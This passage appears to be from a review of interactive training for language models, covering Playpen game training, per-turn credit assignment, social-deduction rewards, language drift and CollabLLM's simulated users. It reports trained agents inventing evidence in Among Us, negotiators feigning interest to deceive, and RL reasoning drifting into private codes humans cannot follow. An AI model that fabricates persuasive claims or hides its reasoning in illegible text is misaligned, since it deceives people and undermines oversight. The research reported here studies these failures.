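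Here $n_i$ is the number of tokens the trained model wrote in game $i$, excluding its partner's. The clipping works as in PPO, with $\varepsilon$ limiting each step, and the last term is the KL penalty used in RLHF. Every token in a game gets the same advantage, whatever it contributed to the result, so even the tokens in a reference game won by luck get +1.73.

The rewards followed the clembench scores fairly closely. Wordle and the reference game gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Taboo gave $1/n$ for a correct guess on try $n$, so even a group of eight wins could provide a training signal if some took fewer tries than others. If the model in training broke a rule, the reward was 0.

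Horst and colleagues describe Playpen as an environment for self-play, but in their GRPO runs Llama played with a frozen GPT-4o-mini, a stronger model from OpenAI. They judged self-play impractical because each update would also change the partner the model was learning to work with. GPT-4o-mini gave the clues in Taboo and the descriptions in the reference game, and Llama guessed. GRPO therefore trained Llama as a listener in these two-player games, and any improvement in giving clues would have to be indirect.

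### Imitation against reward

The seven training games were Taboo, Private/Shared, the reference game, a drawing game and three versions of Wordle. Horst and colleagues used the remaining games only for testing. They say there are eight of these but list results for seven: Codenames, an adventure game, the guessing games GuessWhat and MatchIt, and three map games.

For imitation, they fine-tuned Llama on about 7,000 examples from games that models on the clembench leaderboard had won. They then trained this SFT model with DPO in two ways. The dialogue version used about 10,000 pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful game that started from the same prompt. The turn version used roughly 87,000 pairs in which the two games shared a history up to the turn where they diverged. They applied GRPO to either the original Llama or the SFT model.

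The table also gives scores on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions in a prompt, and the average of scores on MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard, two benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

| Model and training | Trained games (clemscore) | Unseen games (clemscore) | IFEval | Knowledge and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama-3.1-8B**, no game training | 19.39 | 24.58 | 76.88 | 41.86 |
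| SFT | 40.11 | 22.53 | 67.25 | 29.95 |
| SFT, then DPO on dialogues | 32.33 | 19.50 | 68.39 | 26.57 |
| SFT, then DPO on turns | 33.29 | 20.96 | 70.76 | 28.97 |
| GRPO | 24.89 | 33.92 | 76.67 | 41.52 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 24.30 | 31.81 | 75.77 | 42.82 |
| **Llama-3.1-70B**, no game training | 37.24 | 47.37 | 85.16 | 60.56 |
| SFT | 53.60 | 54.40 | 79.38 | 44.91 |
| SFT, then DPO on dialogues | 36.92 | 45.46 | 82.26 | 38.78 |
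| SFT, then DPO on turns | 38.68 | 50.65 | 85.68 | 44.86 |

For the small model, imitation doubled the score on the trained games but slightly lowered it on unseen games and damaged other skills. GRPO raised the score less on the trained games but did much better on the unseen ones, and other skills hardly changed. Horst and colleagues conclude that only interactive learning produced improvements that carried over to new games.

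The results for individual games make this conclusion less certain. GRPO's gain on the trained games depends heavily on one version of Wordle, in which a second player comments on the guesses. Llama played 6.67% of these games validly before GRPO and 3.33% afterwards. The percentages suggest that there were 30 test games, in which case the number of valid games fell from two to one. But the average quality of the valid games rose from 50 to 100, and because every game type has equal weight, this accounts for most of the overall rise in quality. If quality in this version of Wordle had stayed at 50, the clemscore would have risen from 19.39 to about 20.1 instead of 24.89. In Taboo, quality rose by less than three points.

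In the version of Wordle with an extra clue, the original model played no valid games, and GRPO did not change that, as the formula predicts when all eight attempts fail. SFT raised the share of valid games to 23%, since training examples can include moves that the model never makes by itself.

The gain on unseen games is larger, and most of it comes from Llama finishing more games. If the completion rate had risen from 54.53% to 67.38% and quality had stayed the same, the clemscore would have reached 30.4. The biggest contribution came from a map game in which the player has to draw a graph of the explored rooms in a strict format at every step. Llama completed 20% of these games before GRPO and 78% after. The individual results for unseen games average to a clemscore of about 31 rather than the reported 33.92. Without the higher completion rate in the map game, the gain would shrink by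 more than half.

The map and adventure games have only one player. Among the unseen games with a partner, Codenames improved considerably, MatchIt barely changed and GuessWhat got slightly worse. An error analysis found that the original Llama often failed because it ran out of turns, for instance by going in circles on a map, and that GRPO reduced these failures. Horst and colleagues suggest that online training can teach general instruction-following, but the IFEval score did not rise. On this evidence, GRPO seems to have made Llama a more disciplined player, which is useful, but it is not clear that Llama's communication improved.

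The comparison also changed several other things. SFT used other models' games, while GRPO used Llama's own. SFT also had a learning rate 200 times higher and adjusted more layers, so GRPO may have harmed other skills less partly because it changed the model less. SFT depended on the game score too, since the score was used to select the winning games it imitated. Fine-tuning Llama on its own winning games would have been a fairer test of interaction.

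At 70 billion parameters, SFT did generalise. It raised the score on unseen games by seven points and produced the best result of the study, although the model again got worse at knowledge and reasoning. Horst and colleagues lacked the resources to run GRPO at this size, so it is not known whether GRPO would have done better. The 8B result shows that reward can help where imitation fails, but the 70B result shows that imitation can also transfer to new games.

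A more mundane risk is that the reward omits part of what the game scores, as happened with the Private/Shared game. Its quality score depends mainly on the Game Master's checks about what the agent already knows, but Horst and colleagues could not fit these checks into online training and left them out of the reward. The SFT model's quality score in this game was 97, and it fell to 21 after GRPO.

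### Which turn deserves the credit

GRPO and whole-dialogue DPO both apply a single result to every turn of a game. Even turn-level DPO in Playpen assumes that every turn of a winning game is good. Horst and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not hold when a conversation contains corrections, as with the clue that led to "eyesore".

Li (2026), in *Acquire, Repair, Preserve*, aimed the training signal at particular mistakes instead. This entry to the LM Playschool Challenge, a competition built on Playpen, used Qwen3.5-2B, a small model that mostly failed to play. Supervised training on successful games from 16 game types raised its clemscore on a small development set from 13.05 to 43.85. But in Wordle the model still repeated guesses or answered with words of the wrong length. In one game, it reasoned correctly about which letters were in place and then guessed "ringer", which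 has six letters instead of five.

These mistakes are easy for a program to recognise, and also easy to fake. Li took turns from successful Wordle games and made a faulty copy of each reply, either by repeating the previous guess or by cutting the word to four letters. This gave 1,905 pairs in which a good reply $y^+$ and a bad reply $y^-$ follow exactly the same history $h$. DPO then minimises

$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^+\mid h)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid h)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y^-\mid h)}\right]\right).$$

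The text that the replies share before they first differ, including the label "guess:", cancels out, so the training signal comes only from the few tokens that decide whether the guess is allowed. But in a pair of whole dialogues, almost every turn differs, and training may discourage many good moves in the losing game.

The repair raised the clemscore by 2.98 points in the main series of runs and by 1.49 in a controlled rerun. Whole-dialogue DPO, tried earlier from the same starting point, reduced the clemscore to 12.35. The model began to write chatty introductions before its moves, which broke the required format in several games. When Li restricted the preferred dialogues to those of six stronger models, the score recovered only to 25.76.

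Whole-dialogue training failed dramatically, and the repair succeeded only modestly. The development set had only 67 games, and three evaluations of identical weights differed by up to 0.74 points. Li had those three evaluations because of a bug that let two planned training stages, one of them GRPO, run to completion without changing any weights. The repair also did not teach the model to win at Wordle. The model stopped repeating guesses in the development set's three Wordle games, but it began giving invalid words and doubled answers instead. Li targeted those errors with a second round of pairs, and the model still won none of the three games.

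The contrast also does not isolate the effect of training on individual turns, because the whole-dialogue pairs covered many games and contained other models' writing throughout, while the repair pairs came only from Wordle. In Playpen, where the two kinds of DPO used more similar data, turn-level DPO beat dialogue-level DPO in all four comparisons, but by only one to five points. Assigning credit to individual turns seems likely to help, though probably by less than Li's figures suggest.

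Li also tried a method closer to learning from consequences. The current model gave two alternative replies at early turns of Wordle, and a program scored how the rest of each game went. The replies that led to the best and worst games formed a preference pair. This produced only 77 pairs. The clemscore rose by 3.00 in one series and fell by 2.07 in the other, so the experiment doesn't show whether the method works.

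In the official evaluation, the finished model's score rose from 10.67 to 38.92 on the public games. On new types of games it rose only from 3.72 to 7.88, and most of that gain came from related variants of Wordle. Its IFEval score fell from 68.52 to 51.85. Another team using the same 2B model scored 46.01 on the public games and 15.62 on the new types with supervised training alone, which suggests that better examples would have improved the scores more than the repairs did.

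The competition also tested transfer more broadly. All seven entries that started from models with 4 billion parameters or more did worse on new types of games than their starting models. The four entries that improved all used the 2B model, whose starting score was already very low. Li reports only the entries' scores, so it is unclear which training method caused the losses. A smaller experiment by Li on a 4B model is relevant to the SFT results in Playpen. Imitating 700 successful games by other models cut the model's clemscore from 40.75 to 24.36, while imitating 303 of its own successful games cut it only to 35.06. The two runs used different numbers of games, but they suggest that some of the damage comes from copying how other models play.

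### Separate rewards for listening and speaking

In some games, a program can reward each message without waiting for the end of the game. *Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Xia and colleagues, 2025) studies a text version of *Among Us*. Four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while a fifth player, the imposter, tries to kill them. Players see only what happens in their own room. When someone reports a body, each player sends two messages of up to 20 tokens, and then everyone votes on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the imposter or finish all their tasks.

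Winning doesn't reliably show whether anyone said something useful. A crewmate can identify the imposter and still lose because the others voted differently, or vote for the wrong player and win anyway. But the game program has a record of who the imposter is. Before the discussion and after each message, it polls every living crewmate on whom they would vote for and records the probabilities. Sarkar and colleagues derive two training signals from these surveys, which don't affect the game.

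The signal for listening is an ordinary supervised loss. If $q$ is the true imposter and $\tau_t^i$ is everything that crewmate $i$ has seen and heard up to time $t$, the loss is

$$L_{\text{listen}} = -\log \pi(q \mid \tau_t^i).$$

A crewmate who gives the true imposter a probability of 0.2 has a loss of 1.61, and one who gives 0.8 has a loss of 0.22. To reduce the loss, the model has to learn what observations and other players' remarks imply.

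No such right answer exists for speaking, so the reward for a message is the change it causes in what the crewmates believe:

$$B_t = \sum_{k \in C_t} \pi^k(q \mid \tau_t^k), \qquad r_t^{\text{speak}} = B_t - B_{t'},$$

where $C_t$ is the set of living crewmates and $t'$ is the time of the previous survey. Suppose that three crewmates give the true imposter probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. One of them mentions seeing that player leave the room with the body, and the probabilities become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.6. The speaker's reward is 1.7 − 1.2 = 0.5. A remark that turns suspicion on an innocent player gets a negative reward.

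The trained model was RWKV, a recurrent language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Recurrent models process very long histories efficiently, which helped because one player's record of a game was often tens of thousands of tokens long. Without training, both this model and a 7B version won fewer than 20% of games in the standard set-up. Reinforcement learning on the game's own rewards, for winning and completing tasks, raised the win rate considerably. Yet the crewmates remained bad at finding the imposter, and even a model first trained to listen soon went back to voting at random. Adding the listening loss during reinforcement learning produced another large improvement. With the speaking reward as well, crewmates won twice as often as with reinforcement learning alone.

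In the ablations, the speaking reward contributed relatively little of this. Crewmates trained with the listening loss but no speaking reward shared their suspicions in coherent messages. The speaking reward, the component most like an interaction reward, therefore mattered less than supervised training on a fact supplied by the program. This may be partly because a speaker gains nothing from an informative message until someone can interpret it.

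Training then continued in rounds, with imposters learning to mislead the crewmates and crewmates learning to adapt. The crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%, depending on the run. They learned some sensible strategies, such as accusing a suspect directly or reporting who had left the scene, but they also made up evidence. The speaking reward depends only on whether others become more confident about the true imposter, so a false sighting earns as much as a true one if it is equally convincing. Sarkar and colleagues consider this potentially dangerous outside the game.

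In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested the same ideas on newer models and more games. They first trained one player at a time with a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing. In Werewolf, where villagers try to identify the werewolves among them, the average reward rose to about 0.88 during training but ended near 0.38. Results in most other games were similarly unstable.

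One exception was a model that always played the Assassin in Avalon. The Assassin's side can lose the main game and still win if the Assassin correctly names a hidden player called Merlin. The model improved steadily, presumably because so much of its reward depended on one identifiable decision. The reward improved its reading of other players but gave it no reason to contribute to the conversation, and it talked less and less, often just agreeing briefly with the others until the final guess.

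Rewards for specific skills worked more reliably. A 7B Qwen model trained to work out each player's side from part of an Avalon transcript improved from about 55% to 78% accuracy. To measure influence, Zhang and colleagues had the other players vote on a proposed team before and after reading the trained model's message, and rewarded the model when the vote went the intended way. All five models they tested got better at influencing votes. In a Werewolf experiment that used only prompts, asking a 4B model to plan how to influence the others lowered its side's win rate from 21% to 12%. Also asking it to keep track of who was probably a werewolf raised the rate to 34%. This fits the ablations in *Among Us*, since persuasion is little help to a team that doesn't know whom to suspect.

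Training all the players on the good side together, with rewards for identifying roles and coordinating votes, raised their win rate in six-player Werewolf from about 25% to nearly 100%. This result isn't directly comparable with the one from the win-or-lose reward, which was used to train only one player at a time. The preprint is also unfinished in places and describes one of its training curves as a placeholder.

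A similar team, trained on nine-player Werewolf, won 72% to 96% of its games against werewolves played by nine different models. Only the opponents varied in this test, and every player on the good side was a copy of the same trained model. Sarkar and colleagues had kept one crewmate frozen during training because a team that learns together can win through arbitrary conventions that no outsider would follow.

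## How a trained speaker drifts away from ordinary language

The *Among Us* experiments used a frozen crewmate to guard against *language drift*, in which a trained model's words depart from their ordinary form or meaning while its task reward rises. As with Lewis's lantern codes, the reward for success is the same whether the speaker uses English or any other code its partner can decode. A partner that is also being trained can learn to decode almost any code.

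### Swapping red and blue

Take a game in which the speaker sees a triangle or a square, and the listener, who sees neither, has to press the red button for the triangle or the blue button for the square. The speaker can send "push red" or "push blue". Suppose two agents have trained together and ended up using these messages the wrong way round.

| Speaker sees | Right button | Message | Trained partner presses | Person presses |
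|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | Red | "push blue" | Red | Blue |
| Square | Blue | "push red" | Blue | Red |

The two agents win every round together, but the speaker loses every round when the listener is a person. A person who ignored the messages and guessed would win half of the rounds.

Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, worked out when learning leads to the swapped code. Let $s$ be the probability that the speaker names the right button, and $l$ the probability that the listener presses the button named in the message. The pair succeeds if both do this or if neither does, so the success rate and its slopes are

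$$J = sl + (1-s)(1-l), \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial s} = 2l-1, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial l} = 2s-1.$$

Each agent adapts to the other. If the speaker names the wrong button more than half the time, the listener wins more often by pressing the other one. Jacob and colleagues prove that learning in very small steps ends in the swapped code whenever $s + l < 1$ at the start. With $s = 0.2$ and $l = 0.7$, the speaker names the right button 20% of the time, the listener presses the named button 70% of the time, and the pair wins 38% of rounds. The speaker improves a little at first, but the listener abandons the ordinary meanings faster. Both probabilities end at 0, and the pair then wins every round.

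If the sum starts above 1, the pair ends up speaking English. Pretraining should therefore protect the words that both models already use well, and the words they use badly are probably most at risk. *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) reports something similar in a game with 25 words. The agents started with about 65% of the words right. Training them together raised that share, but it raised task success more, so the listener was identifying some properties correctly from the wrong words.

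### Codes in early experiments

Reward does little to produce a language in agents that start with none. In *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017), one agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style, and another has to find out two of these properties by exchanging single symbols with it over two rounds. With 64 possible objects and 64 symbols for each agent, the pair reached 100% accuracy on the training objects by building a codebook in which pairs of symbols stood for whole objects. The answering agent mostly ignored the questions. On new objects, the pair got both properties right only 25.6% of the time.

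Cutting the vocabulary to three question symbols and 12 answer symbols raised success on new objects to 38.5%. The symbols acquired consistent meanings, such as "blue" in reply to a question about colour, only when Kottur and colleagues allowed just four answer symbols and also erased the answering agent's memory between rounds. Success on new objects then reached 74.4%. These agents never knew English, so they didn't drift from it, but the results show that agents can score perfectly with a code that bears little resemblance to human language.

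Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, started with models that could already use English. One model translated French captions into English, and a second translated that English into German. The first model's reward was the log-probability that the second assigned to the correct German sentence, and both models continued to train. The dataset also contains English captions, so Lee and colleagues could measure how far the intermediate English drifted with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a translation matches a reference.

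The German score rose from 16.30 to 24.51, while the English score fell from 27.18 to 12.38. For a picture of an old man in a black jacket looking at a table, the first model wrote "a old teaching black watching on the table table table" and then repeated "table" several more times. The second model's German sentence was nearly right, but it changed the jacket to a shirt. One trained model also used "punk" for "child" in 15 of the 35 development captions that contained "child", although nothing in the training data connected the two words.

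The speaker's drift from ordinary English improved the German score surprisingly little. When Lee and colleagues froze the speaker and trained only the listener, the score still reached 22.37. About three quarters of the improvement therefore came from the listener adapting to ordinary, if imperfect, English, and training the speaker as well added only about two points.

### Drift in form, meaning and use

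Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguish three kinds of drift in a game where a speaker describes one of two cartoon scenes and a listener has to pick it out. One kind, *structural drift*, affects the form of sentences. After training on the reward, one speaker produced "it is camping camping" and kept repeating "camping". A language model that has never seen the pictures can detect this drift because it gives such sentences a very low probability.

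*Semantic drift* affects meaning, as when another speaker wrote "the tent is in the tree" about a tent on the ground. The sentence is good English, so detecting the error requires a model that also takes the picture as input.

*Pragmatic drift* is harder to spot because the message can be fluent and true. In one test, the speaker wrote "Mike has a hat" when Mike had a hat in both scenes. A person could only guess which scene was meant, but the trained listener chose correctly. Lazaridou and colleagues suggest that the pair had given the sentence an extra meaning, such as that the hat was yellow or even that the scene had darker pixels. They measure pragmatic drift by comparing the trained listener's success with people's.

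The table gives results for difficult pairs of scenes, with about 400 human judgements for each speaker.

| Speaker | Success with its training partner (%) | Success with people (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Caption model, no reward | 77 | 78 |
| Reward alone, from scratch | 98 | 50 |
| Caption model fine-tuned on reward | 82 | 62 |
| The same with a KL penalty | 79 | 69 |
| Captioning and reward together | 94 | 71 |
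| Frozen caption model, reward used only to choose among its captions | 83 | 86 |

Whenever training on the reward changed the caption model's weights, people understood its captions less well than before. The best speaker left the caption model unchanged, sampled 20 captions from it, and chose one using a learned estimate of how a listener would interpret each. Less constrained speakers earned more reward because they did much better with their partners, but that advantage did not carry over to people.

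Lazaridou and colleagues isolated pragmatic drift by letting a speaker choose only from captions that people had written for the target scene, so the form and meaning of its language could not drift. When training changed only the choice of caption, people identified the target scene 92% of the time and the speaker's partner 88%. When training also changed the networks the two agents used to process the pictures, the partner's success rose to 96% while people's fell to 88%.

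### What a frozen partner leaves open

A frozen listener keeps pressing the red button when told "push red", so a speaker that swaps the colour words loses reward until it stops. Freezing the listener only partly protects the form of the speaker's language, as the telegraphic summaries showed.

A speaker can still exploit the quirks of a frozen listener. Told that Mike has a hat and shown two scenes in which he does, the listener will usually be biased towards one of them for some accidental reason. If the speaker learns that bias, it gets the same reward as for an informative description. Lazaridou and colleagues retrained four speakers with a frozen listener that had learned from human captions, and all four still did better with it than with people. The gap was one point for the best speaker and 12 points for the one that combined captioning with reward.

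The same weakness appears in longer conversations. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) trained agents to divide books, hats and balls. Each agent had private values for the items, adding up to 10, and its reward was the value of what it got. If the agents failed to agree, both got nothing. The model first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against a copy of itself.

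When Lewis and colleagues updated both agents, the language diverged from human language. They therefore froze the partner and gave the learner one supervised update on the human dialogues after every four reinforcement learning updates. This kept the language usable. Perplexity, which is higher when the model assigns lower probability to real human messages, rose only from 5.47 to 5.86.

| Model | Average score against the frozen partner | Average score with people | Deals reached with people (%) | Score with people, agreed deals only |
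|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5 | 6.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3 | 6.4 |
| Imitation with planning | 7.3 | 5.2 | 72.1 | 7.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with planning | 8.3 | 4.6 | 57.2 | 8.0 |

Lewis and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning beat imitation in negotiations with people holds only if failed negotiations are excluded. With failures scored as zero, as they are in the reward, the model trained with reinforcement learning did worse than the imitation model. Planning, in which the model simulates how the conversation might continue before choosing a message, helped the imitation model more than reinforcement learning did, without changing its weights.

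Models optimized for a high score tended to repeat the same demand in different words. The frozen partner often gave in, but people preferred to walk away with nothing. Some models also opened with "I agree" or "Deal" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Others feigned interest in worthless items to concede later. Their English was fine, but their negotiating style suited the frozen partner, which behaved differently from people.

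### What the remedies cost

In the scene game, adding a KL penalty helped performance with people recover by seven points and lowered it with the training partner by three, but people still did worse than with the original caption model. The penalty can discourage both broken sentences and the use of "punk" for "child", because the starting model would rarely write either for that input. It has less effect on the choice between two captions that the starting model was equally likely to write.

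A reward for sounding like English is weaker still, because it ignores what the message is about. In the translation experiment, Lee and colleagues added the log-probability of the English sentence under a general language model to the reward, and the English score recovered from 12.38 to 21.63. Adding another reward for matching the picture raised it to 23.65. Task performance also improved, with the German score rising from 24.51 to 26.88 with the language model and to 27.87 with both. Lee and colleagues suggest that the restrictions leave fewer possible codes to search, so restricting language can help a learner that would otherwise explore badly.

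Lu and colleagues compared several other remedies in the same translation game. Their unconstrained training used a different method, which passes the listener's error signal back to the speaker, and produced a larger gain in German. The table gives changes in BLEU points relative to the pretrained models.

| Training | German | English |
|---|---|---|
| Speaker frozen, only the listener learns | +5.3 | No change |
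| Task alone | +11.3 | −10.2 |
| Task with supervised training, weight 0.1 | +11.8 | Drifts |
| Task with supervised training, weight 1 | +11.7 | No drift |
| Task with supervised training, weight 5 | +9.0 | No drift |
| Seeded iterated learning | +12.6 | No drift |

Mixing in supervised training on human text works much like the remedy in *Deal or No Deal?*. At a moderate weight, the score was less than a point below the best method's, but too much supervised training made the task harder to learn.

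*Seeded iterated learning* needs no human text after pretraining. It copies the current speaker and listener (the students) to make temporary teachers, then briefly trains the teachers together on the task. The teacher speaker writes messages for many inputs, and the student speaker learns to imitate them for a limited number of steps. The student listener then adapts to the student speaker, and the cycle repeats. The idea comes from research on how languages change as each generation learns from the last. A student with limited practice learns regular patterns more easily than irregular ones, so it should pick up the teacher's useful habits but few of the patterns that only the teachers use. Consistent with this, a separate language model usually assigned a higher probability to the student's English than to its teacher's.

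Whenever Lu and colleagues stopped the cycle and returned to ordinary training, the English score fell sharply while the German score kept rising, so the method had suppressed drift without removing its cause. A follow-up paper, *Supervised Seeded Iterated Learning for Interactive Language Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020), reports that mixed supervised training can collapse late in a run, while seeded iterated learning makes the model worse at predicting human text. The paper combines the two methods to reduce both problems.

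Jacob and colleagues instead gave one listener several speakers with different tasks. Suppose the button game has a second speaker, who has to get the same listener to press blue for the triangle and red for the square. If both speakers start with the same habits, a habit that is wrong in one task is right in the other, so their initial effects on the listener cancel out. Which way the speakers learn then depends on what the listener already takes the words to mean. Jacob and colleagues prove that a listener who starts with $l$ above one half never drifts in this game, however badly the speakers begin.

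Jacob and colleagues also tested the idea in MiniRTS, a strategy game in which the speaker gives orders and the listener controls an army. The speaker could choose only from the 500 commands that people had used most often, so the commands could drift in meaning but not in form. Some listeners built spearmen when told to build swordsmen. They suspect that this happened because spearmen were slightly stronger, so a misunderstanding could help win the game and earn reward.

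Training one listener on three versions of the game reduced such errors. Paired with a speaker that had only imitated people, this listener won 60.7% of games, against 48.4% for a listener trained on the original version alone. With their own speakers, the two listeners won 76.5% and 65.7%. However, the listener trained on three versions had three times as many training games in total, because each version used as many games as the original had alone. When the single-version pair also got three times as many games, it won 86.9%, though its listener still did slightly worse with the imitation speaker (59.2%). Training on several versions therefore seems to help preserve the ordinary meanings of words, but a developer who cares about only one game has to accept longer training or fewer wins.

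### Whether large pretrained models still drift

Most of these experiments used small recurrent networks, which had learned far less English than current language models. A large model starts with a much better grasp of ordinary meanings, which should help, judging by the button game. But a stronger learner may also be better at finding a private code.

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train pretrained models, including a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, on games that pit cooperation against self-interest. Most runs learned to earn higher rewards. In the runs that performed poorly, language drifted, often into replies that broke the required format. This apparently happened because the probabilities that the training program used no longer matched those with which the model had generated its text, which led to bad updates.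 A pretrained model's language can therefore still break down in such training, but this isn't evidence of a private code.

Evidence of something more like a private code comes from single models learning to reason. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) studies training that rewards only the final answer to a problem. The reasoning before the answer resembles a message from the model to itself, so its writer and reader necessarily change together. Sullivan and Koller prove that such a reward sets no limit on how far the reasoning can drift from human language. Supervised training does limit this drift, because it pulls the model towards a fixed set of examples.

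They then trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school arithmetic. To measure legibility, they cut each solution off at ten points and had three other language models guess the answer it was leading to. Llama's and Gemma's solutions were harder to follow after reinforcement learning than after supervised training, but Qwen's were not. Qwen could already solve many of the problems and mainly had to learn to stop after its answer, whereas the other two had to learn something new. This fits Sullivan and Koller's hypothesis that models drift when they learn new skills, although three models are too few to establish it.

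Llama and Gemma models from different training runs were also worse at following each other's reasoning after reinforcement learning than after supervised training. Each run had apparently drifted toward a different code, as one would expect if many codes work equally well.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can reach. Their measure of drift includes the final answers, so a model that always gives the best answer counts as departing from human language even if its reasoning stays perfectly readable. The proof therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a readable model must earn less reward, and they haven't tested how much it would lose in practice.

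They also cite reports on much larger models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning, and a penalty that improved readability lowered its performance. Another study found unintelligible passages in the reasoning of frontier models, and the models did considerably worse without those passages.

This is fairly strong evidence that pretraining doesn't prevent drift in text that only the model itself has to understand. The evidence is weaker for messages between models, because a conversational partner can be frozen or replaced, while a model that reads its own reasoning is both writer and reader, so the two always learn together. A direct test would train two large models together on a shared success reward and compare how well the partners and a new human reader understood the messages.

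## Rewards from conversations with a simulated user

In Taboo, the speaker knows the target and the listener has to work it out. A chat assistant usually has the listener's role, because the user knows what they want but puts only part of it in the first message, and the assistant has to find out or guess the rest. Developers can train an assistant for this with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the human side of the conversation. The easiest kind to build is a *role-playing simulator*, another frozen partner, which is an ordinary chat model prompted to act as a user with a particular goal.

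### Why a reward for the next reply discourages questions

*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) introduced the best-known method of this kind. In a blog post about the project, Wu and Galley (2025) illustrate the problem with a complaint by the journalist Casey Newton. Newton asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that works in a web browser, to help him buy groceries, and expected it to ask where he lived. Instead, it started searching for milk in Des Moines, Iowa.

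Suppose a user asks for an essay on climate change without specifying its length, readers or tone. The assistant can write a draft immediately or ask about the tone first. A judge who sees only the next reply has to compare a complete essay with a question. If a program scores the reply against a reference essay, the question gets zero because there is no essay to score. A labeller who notices the ambiguity can still prefer the question, but can't see what asking it would have achieved.

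The reward for a question should depend on what happens after it, so a fixed bonus would be a poor solution. Wu and Galley point out that questions are essential in Twenty Questions, but that in most tasks an assistant that keeps asking without making progress wastes the user's time.

### Scoring a reply by the conversations that follow

Wu and colleagues therefore let the conversation continue before they score a reply. Let $h$ be the conversation so far, $m$ a possible reply and $g$ the user's goal, which the assistant can't see. The assistant and the simulated user produce a continuation $f$, and the *multiturn-aware reward* is the average score of the resulting conversations:

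$$\mathrm{MR}(m \mid h, g) = \mathbb{E}_{f \sim P(\cdot \mid h, m)}\big[R^*(\tau \mid g)\big], \qquad \tau = (h, m, f).$$

The score of a conversation has three parts:

$$R^*(\tau \mid g) \approx \underbrace{S(\mathrm{Extract}(\tau),\, y_g)}_{\text{task success}} \;-\; \underbrace{\min\big(\lambda\, N(\tau),\, 1\big)}_{\text{token cost}} \;+\; \underbrace{R_{\text{LLM}}(\tau)}_{\text{judge's score}}.$$

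To score task success, the first part of the reward, the trainer extracts the final document, program or answer from the conversation and compares it with a reference solution $y_g$. The second part is a penalty of $\lambda$ for each of the $N(\tau)$ tokens that the user has to read or write, capped at 1. For documents, $\lambda$ is 0.0001, so the penalty reaches the cap at 10,000 tokens. For code and maths, $\lambda$ is 0.0005, so it reaches the cap at 2,000. The third part is a score between 0 and 1 from an LLM judge for qualities such as engagement.

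GPT-4o-mini plays the user. For a writing task, its prompt contains a complete published article that represents what the user wants. The prompt also contains instructions to make vague requests at first, mention preferences, occasionally make mistakes, and not copy from the article.

Simulating every conversation to its end would take a lot of compute, because each reply being scored needs its own simulations. Wu and colleagues therefore set a *forward window* $w$, the maximum number of further turns to simulate, where a turn is one user message and one reply. They use a window of two turns and three sampled continuations, so scoring a reply takes at most six simulated turns. Running three conversations for another eight turns each would take 24. However, the reward leaves out any benefit that appears after the window closes, so a question that helps only four turns later gets no credit.

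The following example uses invented numbers for the climate essay, with each token costing 0.0001. Each entry is an average over the simulated continuations.

| | Draft at once | Ask about tone first |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Tokens | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| Token cost | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Judge's score | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Total | 0.30 − 0.30 + 0.45 = 0.45 | 0.38 − 0.20 + 0.80 = 0.98 |

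Asking first leads to a better essay. It also shortens the conversation, because the user has less to correct. About two thirds of its advantage in reward comes from the judge's score, but without that score, asking first would still earn the higher reward, 0.18 compared with 0.

Comparing replies to the same history also helps with the credit problem from the dialogue games, where every turn of a won game got the same advantage. Here each reply gets its own score, although chance still affects that score because it averages only three continuations.

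Wu and colleagues used these scores to train Llama-3.1-8B in four ways. For the training data, they had GPT-4o write several replies at each turn. They kept the reply with the highest multiturn-aware reward in the conversation, used it as an example for SFT, and paired it with a lower-scoring reply for DPO. They then trained the resulting models further with PPO and online DPO, computing rewards for the replies each model produced during training.

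### Results in simulation

The tests covered three tasks, again with GPT-4o-mini as the user. In document editing, the assistant helps write an article, and BLEU measures how closely the result matches the real one. The coding score is the share of programs that pass their tests, and the maths score is the share of correct answers. Another judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated how interactive the assistant was, on a scale from 0 to 100 in the table. The "proactive prompt" is the original Llama with instructions to ask clarifying questions.

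| Model | Documents: BLEU | Documents: interactivity | Code: passed (%) | Code: interactivity | Maths: correct (%) | Maths: interactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 32.2 | 46.0 | 9.3 | 22.0 | 11.0 | 44.0 |
| Proactive prompt | 35.0 | 62.0 | 11.0 | 33.7 | 12.5 | 46.0 |
| SFT | 35.2 | 68.0 | 11.7 | 42.0 | 13.5 | 58.0 |
| PPO | 38.5 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 40.7 | 13.0 | 52.0 |
| Offline DPO | 36.4 | 82.0 | 12.3 | 46.7 | 15.5 | 50.0 |
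| Online DPO | 36.8 | 92.0 | 13.0 | 52.0 | 16.5 | 60.0 |

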